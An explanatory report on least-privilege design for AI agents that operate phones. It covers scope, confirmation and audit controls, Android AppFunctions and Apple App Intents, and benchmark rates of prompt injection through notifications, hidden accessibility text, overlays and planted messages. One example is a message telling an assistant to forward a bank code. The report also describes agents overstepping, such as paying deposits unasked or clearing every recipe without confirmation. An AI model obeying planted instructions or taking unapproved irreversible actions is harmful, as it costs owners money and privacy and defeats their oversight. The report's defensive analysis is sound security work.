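# Least-privilege permissions for AI agents that operate a phone: scope, confirmation and audit

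## Phone agents and the principle of least privilege

A phone agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that operates someone's phone. The owner describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent opens apps, reads their contents, and sends, books, buys or deletes things for her. Phone makers have begun to build agents into the operating system; *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (2026) lists Apple Intelligence and Google Gemini among the examples.

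To be useful, a phone agent needs much of its owner's access to messages, photos, accounts and payment methods. It also reads many emails and web pages written by strangers. A mistake, or an instruction hidden in that text, can therefore cost the owner money or expose private information. Least privilege, an old rule in computer security, addresses this risk by giving a program only the access its current task needs. The rule is difficult to apply to an agent because its task changes with every request.

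### The agent loop

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is a single operation the agent can call, such as "send message" or "tap here". The paper describes this loop for open-source agents that run on a person's own computer. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe the same loop for agents whose tools include a mobile operating system.

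The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, waits for an event, usually a message from the owner. It gathers the conversation so far, notes that the agent kept from earlier tasks and a description of each tool. It combines this material with the owner's request in one list of messages and sends it to the model. The model's reply either names a tool, with the details needed to run it, or ends the task. If the reply names a tool, the runtime runs it, adds the result to the list and sends the longer list back. This cycle repeats until the model ends the task or the runtime reaches its step limit.

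Suppose an owner asks her agent to tell Anna that she is running late and to move their dinner booking by half an hour. The agent reads the recent chat with Anna, chooses the messaging tool, sends the message, and reads the chat again to check that it went out. It then does much the same in the restaurant's app. Some apps offer functions that an agent can call directly, but in others the agent has to operate the screen as a person would. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and Derqui, 2026) examines two Android frameworks that operate the screen, MobileRun and Mobile-Use. Both rely mainly on the accessibility tree, a structured description of what is on the screen, and supplement it with screenshots.

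The model operates the phone indirectly. It writes text that names an action, and ordinary code carries out the action. Between these two steps, a designer can add an enforcement point, which is code outside the model that compares every action with a policy and can block it. Most of the serious proposals for securing agents depend on an enforcement point.

The list of messages is vulnerable because it holds both the owner's request and a stranger's email. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) acknowledges that current models have no rigorous way to keep the two separate. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all of them mixed trusted and untrusted material in this way.

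### How phones keep apps apart

Phones already apply a version of least privilege to apps. Android isolates each app in a sandbox, adapting the method Linux uses to keep the users of a shared computer out of each other's files. According to Android's *Application Sandbox*, the system treats every app as a separate user, with its own ID and process, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) enforces the separation. An app that tries to read another app's data, or to dial the phone without permission, fails because it lacks the necessary privileges.

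Android grades app permissions by risk. Normal permissions, such as the one for changing the wallpaper, can do little harm, and the system grants them at installation without asking the owner. Runtime permissions cover private data, such as contacts, calendar and location, and sensitive hardware, such as the microphone. Special permissions cover a few very powerful operations, such as drawing over other apps, and the owner switches them on in the settings.

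Through version 5.1 of Android, owners granted even the riskier permissions all at once when they installed an app. Since version 6.0, according to Android, an app has to request them while it is running, and the system shows a dialog asking the owner whether to allow that kind of access. Android 10 let owners choose between allowing access always and allowing it only while the app is in use. Both changes brought the grant closer to the time when the app needs access. Android advises developers to request access as late as they can. For example, an app that sends voice messages should request the microphone only after the user presses the button to record one.

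App permissions depend on the app having a fixed purpose. As Christodorescu and colleagues explain, a developer who knows what the app does can list the permissions it needs, and an outsider can inspect the code to see whether the list is reasonable. For an agent, the only guide to what access it needs is the owner's request, and her next request may need quite different access. Their example is a request to comment on one numbered item in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The right policy lets the agent open that item and write in its comment box, and do nothing else. If the owner then asks for a summary of the same item, the right policy changes. Wiping the agent's context first would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. Keeping the context means working out a new policy while that context contains untrusted text.

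The sandbox is also built on the assumption that each app acts for itself. When an agent taps "send" in a messaging app, the kernel registers only the messaging app, using permissions it has had for years. The agent can also move information that the sandbox would never let one app take from another, by reading it in the first app and typing it into the second. Permission dialogs become less useful too, because an owner who has just pressed the voice-message button knows why a microphone request has appeared, but she may not know if the agent pressed it.

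A phone permission can give an agent more access than its task requires. Suppose an agent needs to use one conversation with Anna and one restaurant booking. Permission to read messages gives it access to every conversation on the phone for as long as the grant lasts. This excess access is called over-privilege.

### The rule of 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting information on shared machines. The sixth, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reproduces the page containing this definition for a university course in computer security.

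Saltzer and Schroeder gave three reasons for least privilege. It limits the damage from an accident or error. It reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended uses of privilege less likely. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. The rule suits agents because none of these benefits depends on the program behaving correctly.

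Two other security design principles support least privilege. "Fail-safe defaults" means that a program starts with no access and has to receive each permission explicitly, so a designer's oversight tends to cause a refusal, which somebody will notice. "Complete mediation" means that the system checks every access to every object. A rule that covers an agent's function calls but not its taps on the screen would violate this principle.

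The 1975 paper could assume that a program had a specific job its designer knew in advance, such as running payroll. Díaz and colleagues at Google extend the principle for agents. They argue that an agent's permissions should follow its purpose and what the user currently wants, because a minimum fixed in advance is not enough. A general-purpose agent should be unable to delete files while it is helping with creative writing, even if it may delete them in a later task.

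### Confused deputies and prompt injection

A hotel guest tells the porter to fetch a suitcase from room 214. The porter's key opens every room, so he fetches it, but the suitcase belongs to somebody else. The guest had no key to that room, and he got the suitcase because the porter used the hotel's authority on the guest's word.

Security engineers call the porter a confused deputy. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler, which turns programmers' code into runnable programs, had permission to write files in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. In Hardy's account, one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler's code was correct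 when it was written, but became wrong when the company added the permission. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters"; it had no way to specify whose authority it was using to open a given file.

Tymshare's engineers tried letting the compiler switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify one object and carry the right to use it, so a program cannot apply that right to anything else. The phone equivalent would be a tool that can message only Anna, instead of a "send message" tool that takes any recipient. Phones had confused-deputy flaws before they had agents. According to Android, some came from apps that left their files open to every other app, which Android 9 and later versions do not allow newer apps to do.

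Unlike Hardy's compiler, a language model often fails to distinguish instructions from data. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in content the agent reads, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Suppose the owner asks for a summary of her unread messages, and one from an unknown number includes a line telling any assistant that reads it to forward her latest bank security code to the sender. The sender has no access to the phone and has installed nothing on it. If the agent obeys, it becomes a compromised agent, which follows someone else's instructions while still holding its owner's access. Deivasigamani and colleagues found that the frameworks they tested treated passive text on the screen as trusted instructions, though how often varied a great deal with the setup.

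Making an agent ignore every instruction except its owner's would guard against planted instructions but severely limit its usefulness, since an owner may want it to open the school's email and follow the instructions in it. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to software that loads extra code while it is running, which is useful but a perennial security problem. They distinguish a legitimate adjustment of the task from an attack by where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Unlike a web browser, which can tell which site a script came from, an agent seldom has reliable information about the source of a sentence. Díaz and colleagues warn that if the agent stores a planted instruction in its notes, the instruction may also influence unrelated tasks later.

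### Three sources of harm

An agent may simply make a mistake. In an example from Díaz and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email Mike about a project, and the agent sends confidential material to the wrong Mike. An agent might also misread a button on a complicated website and buy something by accident.

An agent may also overstep in order to finish its task. If the restaurant's app requires a deposit to move the booking, the agent may pay it from the saved card. If the app requires the owner's location, the agent may press "allow". In both cases the agent has understood the request and nobody has attacked it, but it has taken a step that the owner had not agreed to and might have refused. More access generally improves an agent's performance on the task, which conflicts with limiting its permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues regard this conflict as basic to giving agents permissions.

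The last possibility is that the agent is compromised, by prompt injection or some other route. The attack may come from text planted in a message or web page, or from an app itself. *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* argues that people who vet apps must now check whether an app might manipulate an agent as well as whether it might deceive a person.

Díaz and colleagues group errors and injected commands together as "rogue actions", but it helps to separate the sources of harm because they call for different protection. Narrower permissions do little to stop an agent from emailing the wrong Mike if both Mikes are in the address book, but the owner may catch the mistake if she sees the name before the email goes. An agent that oversteps may follow a clear written instruction to stay within bounds, but a compromised agent cannot be relied on to do so, since the attacker's text may override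 the instruction. Pirch and colleagues therefore treat the model as an operating system treats an untrusted user, and require that protection hold even when an attacker fully controls the model. Written guidance to the model fails that requirement because only the model applies it. A model that refuses 99 per cent of improper requests also fails because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an attacker can search for the remaining one per cent.

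### Scope, confirmation and audit

Anyone who hands a phone to an agent has to decide what it can access, when it must ask, and what record it leaves. Scope covers which apps, data and operations the agent may use, and for how long. Confirmation means asking the owner about one action the agent is about to take, so it is much more specific than a permission dialog. Audit relies on a log of what the agent did, when, in which app and on whose authority.

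Saltzer and Schroeder described the elements of scope, confirmation and audit. Their glossary includes the "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, so that a person has a chance to use judgement and intervene. It also defines a "principal" as the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore the unit of accountability. Google's three principles for agents express the same ideas in newer terms.

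| Question | Control | Google's principle | What Díaz and colleagues want from designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the agent reach? | Scope | Limited powers | Permissions that fit the purpose and the current request; no way for the agent to widen them; a way for the owner to inspect and revoke them |
| When must it ask? | Confirmation | Human controllers | A reliable distinction between the owner's instructions and other input; explicit approval for critical or irreversible actions |
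| What record remains? | Audit | Observable actions | Secure logs of inputs, tools, parameters and outputs, with the reasoning where feasible |

"Human controllers" is broader than confirmation because it also covers whose instructions count when several people share an agent. "Observable actions" involves more than keeping a log. Designers should also label each tool as read-only or able to make changes, and the interface should show the owner what the agent intends to do before it acts.

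Google enforces an agent's limits with a policy engine, which intercepts each action before it happens and allows it, blocks it or sends it to the owner for approval. In an example from Díaz and colleagues, the engine blocks any purchase above $500 and requires confirmation for those between $100 and $500. Neither rule depends on the model's judgement, so both still apply if the agent is compromised.

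Google's advice to outside developers is narrower because it concerns a model inside a single app. Android's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends a few single-purpose tools, the fewest possible Android permissions, and a dialog before the model deletes data, sends messages, makes purchases or changes critical settings. The page covers scope and confirmation but gives no advice on keeping a record.

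These documents are guidance and report no tests of whether the controls work. Practice lags behind them, at least among the open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues reviewed, few of which have fine-grained permissions. IronClaw, designed with security as a main aim, has only four coarse permissions for its sandboxed tools.

Even a well-built policy engine has trouble with context. Díaz and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a document and then sends an email. The owner may have asked the agent to email a summary to a colleague, or the agent may be compromised and stealing the document. A fixed rule about reading and sending cannot distinguish between these cases.

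## How phone agents get misled, and how often

A policy engine has to allow for a compromised agent, and how strict it should be depends partly on how often agents are compromised. Since 2024, several research groups have estimated this by planting instructions in content that a phone agent reads and counting how often the agent acts on them. Overall rates in tests from 2025 and 2026 range from about 7 to 86 per cent. Much of the spread comes from differences in the model and the attacker's effort.

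### What an attacker needs for each channel

Messages and emails require the least access from an attacker, because anyone who knows the owner's phone number or email address can put text in front of her agent without installing anything on her phone. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWorldSafety*, found that such messages frequently misled all four general-purpose models they tested. They suggest that agents rarely question a message addressed to the owner because it seems authoritative.

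Anyone with an ordinary account can post content inside an app, such as a product description on a shopping site or a reply on a social network. Outside content can also end up among the owner's own records, as when a stranger's invitation becomes an event in her calendar or an email attachment is saved to her downloads. An agent may then treat the text as something the owner stored herself. Deivasigamani and colleagues also planted text in the notes for a contact called "Mom", which a stranger would find much harder to reach.

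An attacker can get text into the owner's notifications through an installed app or by sending her a message that triggers a notification. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) left notifications out of their tests in *Mobile Probe* because banners vanish quickly and Android cuts the preview short. That reasoning applies to an agent that happens to see a banner while doing something else, but not to one asked to summarize the owner's recent notifications, the case Deivasigamani and colleagues tested.

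Some channels for misleading an agent require the attacker to have an app on the owner's phone. The accessibility tree can contain text that the agent reads but the app never displays to the owner. Android's sandbox stops outsiders from adding such text to someone else's app, as Jin and colleagues point out, so the attacker has to supply an app and get the owner to install it. An attacker who puts false dialog boxes in a modified copy of a popular app must also get the owner to install that copy. To draw a window over other apps, the attacker also needs the owner to grant a special permission. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume in *From Assistants to Adversaries* that an attacker might persuade the owner to grant it.

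Planted text can also reach the agent without appearing on the screen. An outside service that the agent calls as a tool may return such text if an attacker controls the service or has tampered with its data. The text could also come from the MobileRun framework's "AppCards", stored guides to particular apps that the agent consults while planning, but an attacker would have to alter one of those guides.

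### Early findings

*MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on Android emulators, programs that imitate a phone on a computer. It has 200 everyday tasks with no attacker and 50 tasks with planted instructions. A later edition covers ten main models, including GPT-5, and describes the agents as "highly vulnerable" to prompt injection.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues examined five research frameworks and four assistants from phone makers and app companies, which the paper does not name. They identified 11 places where an attacker could interfere and found weaknesses in every agent, with the worst open to eight kinds of attack. All nine failed against pop-ups and transparent windows laid over the screen. The results show that commercial products are vulnerable too, but not how often an attack would succeed, which later tests have tried to measure.

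### Success rates since 2025

*Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven agents on 58 tasks in eight emulated apps. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o mini. The researchers altered text on the screen and checked whether the agent took a particular wrong step, such as tapping the wrong item or ending the task early. Text written by people misled the agents 28.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 9.8 per cent for crude generic text. Attempts to make the agent stop early succeeded most often, at 43.1 per cent. A wrong tap or an abandoned task is usually just a nuisance, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would give away money or private files.

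Chen and colleagues measured more serious outcomes. They adapted 142 ordinary tasks across 13 apps, running on emulators, and planted text through five kinds of carrier: messages addressed to the owner, web pages, community posts, stored records and tool responses. They sorted the possible harms into seven categories:

- disclosure of sensitive information
- exposure of details that threaten the owner's physical safety, such as her location
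- financial harm
- unauthorised actions, such as sending something to the wrong person
- disruption of data or settings
- fabricated content
- the spread of harmful content

A program checked the final state of the emulated phone to see whether the harm had occurred. A language model judged the unclear runs. A human expert reviewed 76 of those runs and agreed with the model on 70.

In the table, a run counts as "misled" if the agent carried out the planted instruction or started to. The rate excludes runs in which the agent never reached the planted text.

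| Model | Runs that reached the text, of 142 | Misled | Rate | Owner's task completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 130 | 87 | 66.9% | 39 |
| Qwen3.5 | 124 | 64 | 51.6% | 58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 118 | 58 | 49.2% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 120 | 57 | 47.5% | 53 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 106 | 47 | 44.3% | 54 |
| MAI-UI | 89 | 36 | 40.4% | 42 |

The first four are general-purpose models, and each was more likely to follow the planted instruction than to finish the owner's task safely. The last two are models trained specifically to operate screens. They followed the planted instruction least often, but they also got lost most often before reaching it, so Chen and colleagues doubt that they are more resistant.

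For every model, attacks were least effective when delivered through tool responses. Most models had high rates of disruption, fabricated content and disclosure of sensitive information. Financial harm was common only with Gemini 3 Pro.

Deivasigamani and colleagues ran 420 trials on physical phones, testing MobileRun and Mobile-Use with two models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. Nearly all the attacks had the same harmless aim of making the agent leave its task, look up the phone's build number in the settings and report it. The table shows how often the attacks fully succeeded. Each MobileRun figure comes from 20 trials and each Mobile-Use figure from five.

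| Where the text was | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Window over the app in use | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Window from another app | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| Hidden accessibility text | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Calendar event | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Note | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
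| Contact | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Average of the eight | 80% | 49% | 75% | 15% |

Altered AppCards, which only MobileRun uses, succeeded in all 20 trials. Including them raises MobileRun's averages to 82 per cent with Gemma and 54 per cent with Qwen.

Mobile-Use with Qwen was the most resistant combination, but its zero success rates should be read with caution, because an attack that works 30 per cent of the time would still fail five times in a row in about one case in six. The agent also took at least one unauthorised step in 27.5 per cent of trials, nearly twice the rate of completed attacks. If that step were a payment or a sent message, it would do harm even if the attack went no further.

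Evidence is mixed on whether screenshots protect agents against hidden text, which they could do by letting the agent compare the description of the screen with its appearance. In MobileRun, adding screenshots lowered the attacks' success rate in three of four comparisons and raised it slightly in the fourth. Liu and colleagues found the opposite in a separate test on still screens. GPT-4o followed misleading text 29 per cent of the time with only the text description, and 44 per cent with the image as well.

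Jin and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the testers adapted the text to each agent than when they reused fixed text. They tested three agents on 83 cases in 12 emulated apps. Two used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the third was a version of GUI-Owl small enough to run on a phone. Fixed texts from earlier benchmarks succeeded in 6.8 and 8.0 per cent of cases against the Gemini agents and 34.5 per cent against GUI-Owl. With adapted text, the rate rose to between 85 and 86 per cent for all three.

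The testers behind the higher figure had up to 15 live attempts at each case and could observe the agent's behaviour between attempts, so the figure is not the chance that a single message from a stranger will work. A determined attacker with a copy of the same agent could rehearse in much the same way, which makes the figure relevant to attacks on popular products. The lower figures are closer to what an attacker would achieve by reusing old text.

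Fixed tests can also make a clumsy agent look secure if they count a run as safe when the agent misses the planted text. When an expert chose in advance where to plant the text, the three agents missed it in 12 to 23 per cent of cases. The rates from Chen and colleagues exclude such runs.

### Results with and without an attacker

Chen and colleagues also ran the same tasks without planted text for one model, Qwen3.5. It completed 89 of the 142 tasks with no attacker and 58 with one. The drop of 31 combines different kinds of failure, because the second count excludes any run in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, even if it also finished the owner's task. On tasks that used outside tools, the number fell only from 15 to 14.

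Most of the runs the attacker diverted would have failed anyway. Chen and colleagues infer that an agent struggling with its task may follow a planted instruction because it offers a clear next step. Jin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their adapted attacks succeeded 87 to 97 per cent of the time on tasks that an agent could not complete even without an attack, which is higher than each agent's overall rate.

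The agents tested by Liu and colleagues completed about 26 per cent of their tasks on average with no attacker. Planted text written by humans lowered this by about 10 percentage points, but the drop varied widely between agents. UGround running on GPT-4o, one of the strongest agents, fell from 48 to 12 per cent when the planted text was meant to make it stop early. Weak agents lost little because they completed few tasks even without an attack.

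Jin and colleagues measured how often agents still completed the owner's task after an attack that stole or altered data, counting only tasks the agent could normally do. The Gemini agents did so 68 and 65 per cent of the time, and GUI-Owl did so 46 per cent of the time. A failed task gives the owner a reason to look at what happened, but an owner who judges the agent by whether the job got done would miss many of these attacks.

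These comparisons count lost tasks. They do not measure how often the same agents disclose files or misdirect messages when there is no attacker, so they cannot show how much of that harm is due to the attack. Agents also cause harm without an attacker, for instance by granting an app a permission it does not need. Lee and colleagues include 100 high-risk tasks with no attacker. In one, the owner asks the agent to share an image file, and the image turns out to show her credit card details. The agents often went ahead with such tasks.

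### What the tests can show about phones in use

An emulator lets researchers start every run from the same state and inspect the result without endangering anyone's accounts. Tests on emulators measure how often an agent goes wrong once it has read text planted to mislead it. None of these studies measures how often agents on ordinary phones encounter such text. Spam filters and moderators may remove some of it first, and attackers may have little interest in phone agents until more people use them.

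The test set-ups also differ from products on sale. Chen and colleagues ran each task once and simplified some tasks so that more agents would reach the text. They did not test notifications or windows drawn over other apps, and they acknowledge that a system with compulsory confirmations or strict tool permissions might give different results. Jin and colleagues used no banking or health apps, where a mistake could be especially harmful.

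The trials by Deivasigamani and colleagues remove some of these doubts because they used real phones, with genuine notifications and standard apps such as Chrome and Telegram. But a computer controlled the phones through a cable, and the researchers wrote all the content. A settings page left open from an earlier trial may also have made some attacks easier. The tests are therefore good evidence that planted text can take over a phone agent, but they are not a reliable basis for estimating how many owners will suffer a loss.

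### Whether newer models resist better

The studies use different tasks and count success differently, so their headline rates do not form a trend. Human-written text misled the agents in *Hijacking JARVIS* 28.8 per cent of the time in 2025. In 2026, text from that benchmark and one other misled the Gemini 3.1 Pro agents in 7 to 8 per cent of cases. Jin and colleagues attribute the lower rate mainly to the old text fitting badly into new apps. Once the testers adapted the text, the same agents did no better than the much smaller GUI-Owl.

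More capable models are not reliably harder to mislead. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro was misled most often. The lighter Gemini 3 Flash was misled 57.9 per cent of the time, which fell to 51.2 per cent with its reasoning mode switched off. This is partly because a capable agent is better at carrying out any instruction, including an attacker's. The choice of model still matters a good deal, as the gap between Gemma and Qwen in Mobile-Use shows.

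Warning the model helps somewhat. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen3.5 to distrust content it found on the phone, the share of runs in which it was misled fell from 51.6 to 37.0 per cent. But the number of runs in which it resisted the attack and failed to finish the owner's task rose from 2 to 20. Adding a scanner for planted instructions and a check before each action lowered the misled share only to 35.7 per cent, or two fewer runs.

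The leading companies have released newer models since these tests, and those models may well have lower rates. No model or warning tested so far has brought the overall rate to zero.

### The worst permitted action

Even a low success rate leaves a substantial risk when an agent reads strangers' text every day. Suppose each planted text has a chance *p* of misleading the agent, independently of the others. After *n* texts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 15 per cent, the average for Mobile-Use with Qwen, ten texts give the attacker an 80 per cent chance of success. At 1 per cent, a hundred texts give a 63 per cent chance. Real attempts are not fully independent, because an agent that has resisted a text once may resist it again, but an attacker can change the wording.

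The rate *p* also doesn't measure the size of the loss. Once an agent is compromised, the attacker chooses what it does, so a designer should assume it will take the most harmful action that the enforcement point permits. The loss from that action is an upper bound on the loss from any one misled action. Better models make this loss less likely, while narrower permissions reduce its size even if the designer has badly misjudged how likely it is.

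Limits on an agent have to cover the combined effect of its actions. In Google's example of a purchase rule, the engine asks for confirmation of any purchase of $100 or more. A compromised agent could make 20 purchases of $99 each and spend $1,980 without triggering a confirmation request, so the rule also needs a limit on total spending.

Liu and colleagues asked an agent to delete one recipe from a recipe app. A false message planted on the screen led the agent to conclude that the app was faulty, so it opened the phone's settings and cleared all the app's data, which deleted every recipe. The message had not told it to clear anything, and the agent did not ask the owner first.

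An agent with access to the phone's settings could have wiped any app's data in this way. An agent confined to the recipe app could have deleted the owner's recipes, but nothing else. An agent with permission for a single deletion could have deleted only one wrong recipe. The model might be equally easy to mislead in all three cases.

This argument does not justify removing every permission that could cause harm, because that would leave the agent unable to do much that is useful. The owner may reasonably accept a moderate chance of the worst permitted action, for the convenience, if it would cost her a few dollars, but even a very low chance may be too high if it would empty her savings account.

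Permissions also cannot limit what the owner does with the agent's answers. In tests by Chen and colleagues, fabricated content was among the harms with the highest rates. An agent that is only allowed to read the owner's messages can still give her a false account number for a bill, and she may then make the payment herself.

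## What the operating system lets an agent reach

The worst thing a compromised agent can do depends partly on how it accesses an app. It may call functions the app has declared, operate the app's screen, or run commands in a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. These routes differ in who grants access, how narrowly they can limit it, how much the phone can detect about the agent's actions, and how the owner can revoke access.

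Some of the controls are so new that few phones have them. Google released Android 17 on June 16, 2026, according to Android Authority, and its second quarterly update, QPR2, on November 10 (Bonggolto, 2026, *Android 17 QPR2 is here*). By early December only Google's Pixel phones could get QPR2, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Android & Pixel* (2026), so the controls it introduced were not yet available on Samsung or Xiaomi phones.

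### How an app offers functions to an agent

On Android 16 and later, AppFunctions lets apps declare functions that authorised agents can find and call. Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* compares it to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools on a server, except that the functions run on the phone.

The developer of a to-do app, for example, writes a function that creates a task from a title, a due time and a place. She marks the function as available to agents and describes it in ordinary words. When she builds the app, a Google library produces a file that lists all such functions and the details each one needs. Android reads this file and adds the functions to an index on the phone.

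The owner then asks her agent to remind her to collect a package from work at five. The agent looks through the index, picks the to-do app's function, fills in the title, time and place, and asks Android to run it. Android checks that the agent is allowed to make the call, passes the request to the to-do app, and returns the result to the agent, so the owner doesn't have to open the app.

A declared function can be much narrower than the app that provides it. For example, an agent given only a function for creating tasks cannot delete them. But the developer decides how narrow each function is, and some useful functions are broad. One of Google's examples searches the owner's email for any words the agent supplies. An agent needs this to find a noodle recipe someone sent the owner, but a compromised agent could use it to find a bank statement.

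Functions also bring outside text into the agent's list of messages. The recipe comes from an email, and the same search could return a stranger's email. The function descriptions are outside text too, since app developers write them and the agent reads them when choosing which function to call. Developers can add notes on how an agent should combine their functions and what constraints it should observe. These notes guide the model, so they offer little protection once it is compromised.

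### Who may call a function

To call another app's functions, an agent needs the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission, which the phone's owner cannot give to an agent she has downloaded. Only privileged system apps can have it, according to a comment in the copy of Android's code kept by e Foundation, which develops its own version of Android. Android Developers likewise limit it to authorised system assistants. In practice, Google and the phone makers choose which agents can call other apps' functions this way.

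The permission is the first of three checks in Android's public source code, according to *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, a chapter of aospbooks' unofficial guide to that code. The second is a list of approved agents, which Android builds from a built-in entry, a part that can change remotely, and a part that developers can edit for testing. The third is a record, for each pair of agent and app, of whether the system granted access in advance and whether the owner has allowed or refused it.

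Keeping a record for each pair of assistant and app is an improvement on a permission that covers the whole phone. When an owner gives Gemini access to her notes app, she does not also give it access to her bank's app, or give any other assistant access. However, the same permission covers both reading and deleting notes. The app's developer can disable a single function, but only for every caller at once.

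Since Android 17, an app can also register a function while one of its screens is open and withdraw it when the screen closes, according to Android Developers' *AppFunctionManager*, the technical reference for the system. A banking app could offer a function for completing a transfer only while the phone's owner has that transfer open. This is close to least privilege, but it depends on each developer choosing to implement it.

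### "Always allow" by default

The same reference describes a property, added in version 37.2, with which an app declares that it supports "runtime user control" of its functions. Unless an app makes this declaration, Android grants callers "always allow" access by default when the owner installs the app. The owner can still restrict or block that access in the settings.

Google gives compatibility as the reason, since apps written before the property existed might otherwise stop working with assistants. It also plans to ignore the property in a future release. Google may then intend to apply the owner's control to every app, but the reference has no details of what will follow.

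The default helps only callers that Android has already authorised, so a malicious app that the owner downloads gains nothing from it. For an authorised assistant, though, it reverses the principle of fail-safe defaults, because the assistant has access until somebody takes that access away. It also resembles the permissions that Android apps received at installation before version 6.0, except that the assistant gains access rather than the app being installed. An owner who has just installed a notes app has little reason to look for a setting about an assistant.

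Apps that are no longer maintained will keep the looser default longest. The version number suggests that the property arrived with QPR2, which includes a minor update to the developer tools, but the notes on the QPR2 betas by Android Developers (2026) do not mention the property, so this is an inference.

For now, few apps participate, which limits what this default exposes. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, February 2026) described Gemini fetching pictures from Samsung Gallery on the Galaxy S26 and working with calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several makers. When Android 17 came out in June, the wider Gemini integration was still in a private preview with trusted testers, according to *Android 17 is Here* (Android Developers). Developers now apply to join a preview programme and submit their app, and only testers they name can use the connection until Google publishes it.

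### What Android can see of a call

A function call is far easier to check than a tap because it names the app, the function and the details. An enforcement point could therefore allow a message to Anna and block the same message to an unknown number. According to aospbooks, Android checks the agent's identity, its access to the app, any restriction set by an employer, and whether the function is switched on, but not the recipient of a message or the amount of a payment.

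When an agent calls a function in an app, Android tells the app which agent is calling and supplies the signing details needed to verify that identity. A bank's developers could use this to refuse unfamiliar agents, or to allow a balance enquiry but ask the owner about a transfer. Android's code also keeps a history of these calls, which records the agent, the app, the time and the duration. The fields that aospbooks lists do not include the function's name, so an entry could show that Gemini used the notes app without showing whether it read a note or deleted one.

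A phone's owner can block the assistant from an app in the settings. Google can remove an agent from the remote part of the approved list, which would cut it off from every app's functions. Neither step recovers what the agent has already read. The agent may also still be able to open some files for a while, because an app can answer a call with a link to a photo and temporary permission to open it. According to aospbooks, this permission typically lasts until the phone restarts.

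### Privileges that come with being the assistant

An assistant can also hold ordinary app permissions, and it is exempt from one of Android 17's restrictions on reading text messages. To keep criminals from using the one-time codes that banks send by text, Android 17 delays many apps' access to such messages for three hours, by which time the code is normally useless. According to Android Developers, the delay doesn't apply to the phone's default assistant, its messaging app or the apps that go with connected devices.

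The exemption is useful because an owner may want her assistant to read a code out or fill it in. But it also means that the delay doesn't protect against a planted message with instructions to forward the latest bank code. An assistant that can read and send texts could follow those instructions.

For other apps, Android 17 moves towards narrower permissions. A new contact picker lets the owner choose which contacts to share and limit access to certain details, such as phone numbers, for a limited time. A new location button gives an app the owner's precise location for the current session only. Both require the owner to press something when the app needs access. An agent works while its owner is not pressing anything, so this way of tying access to a task does not carry over to it directly.

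### Apple's App Intents

Apple's counterpart to AppFunctions is App Intents, which it introduced with iOS 16 in 2022. A developer declares an action and the inputs it takes, and system features such as Siri and the Shortcuts app can then run it. As on Android, the developer decides how much each action can do.

Apple's design gives developers two further controls over individual actions. The first is an authentication policy, which can let an action run at any time, require that the owner has authenticated, or require that she has unlocked the device that will carry it out. A weather query might run on a locked phone, but an action that unlocks the front door should not. The second is a request for confirmation, in which the action's code pauses, shows the owner what it is about to do, and continues only if she agrees.

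Google's overview of AppFunctions describes no equivalent authentication setting for an individual function. An Android developer can add a check to the function but has to design it herself. Apple's approach makes the safer choice easier but doesn't require it. If a developer leaves confirmation out of an action that sends money, the framework can't detect that the action needed it. Neither control lets the app determine whether the request came from the owner or from a planted instruction.

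### Gemini on the screen

Many apps declare no functions that an agent can call, so an agent can use them only by operating the screen. Google began a preview of screen operation in February 2026 on the Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones. McCullough describes a beta limited to selected food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the United States and Korea. Google therefore set the first limit on what the agent can reach, by choosing apps in which a typical mistake costs about as much as a dinner or a taxi ride.

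According to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, Gemini starts automating a task only when the phone's owner tells it to, and it can reach the apps she allows and nothing else on the phone. She can watch it work, and a marker that she cannot dismiss stays at the top of the screen while it runs. McCullough adds that she can take over at any point. Google also intends Gemini to ask before it buys anything.

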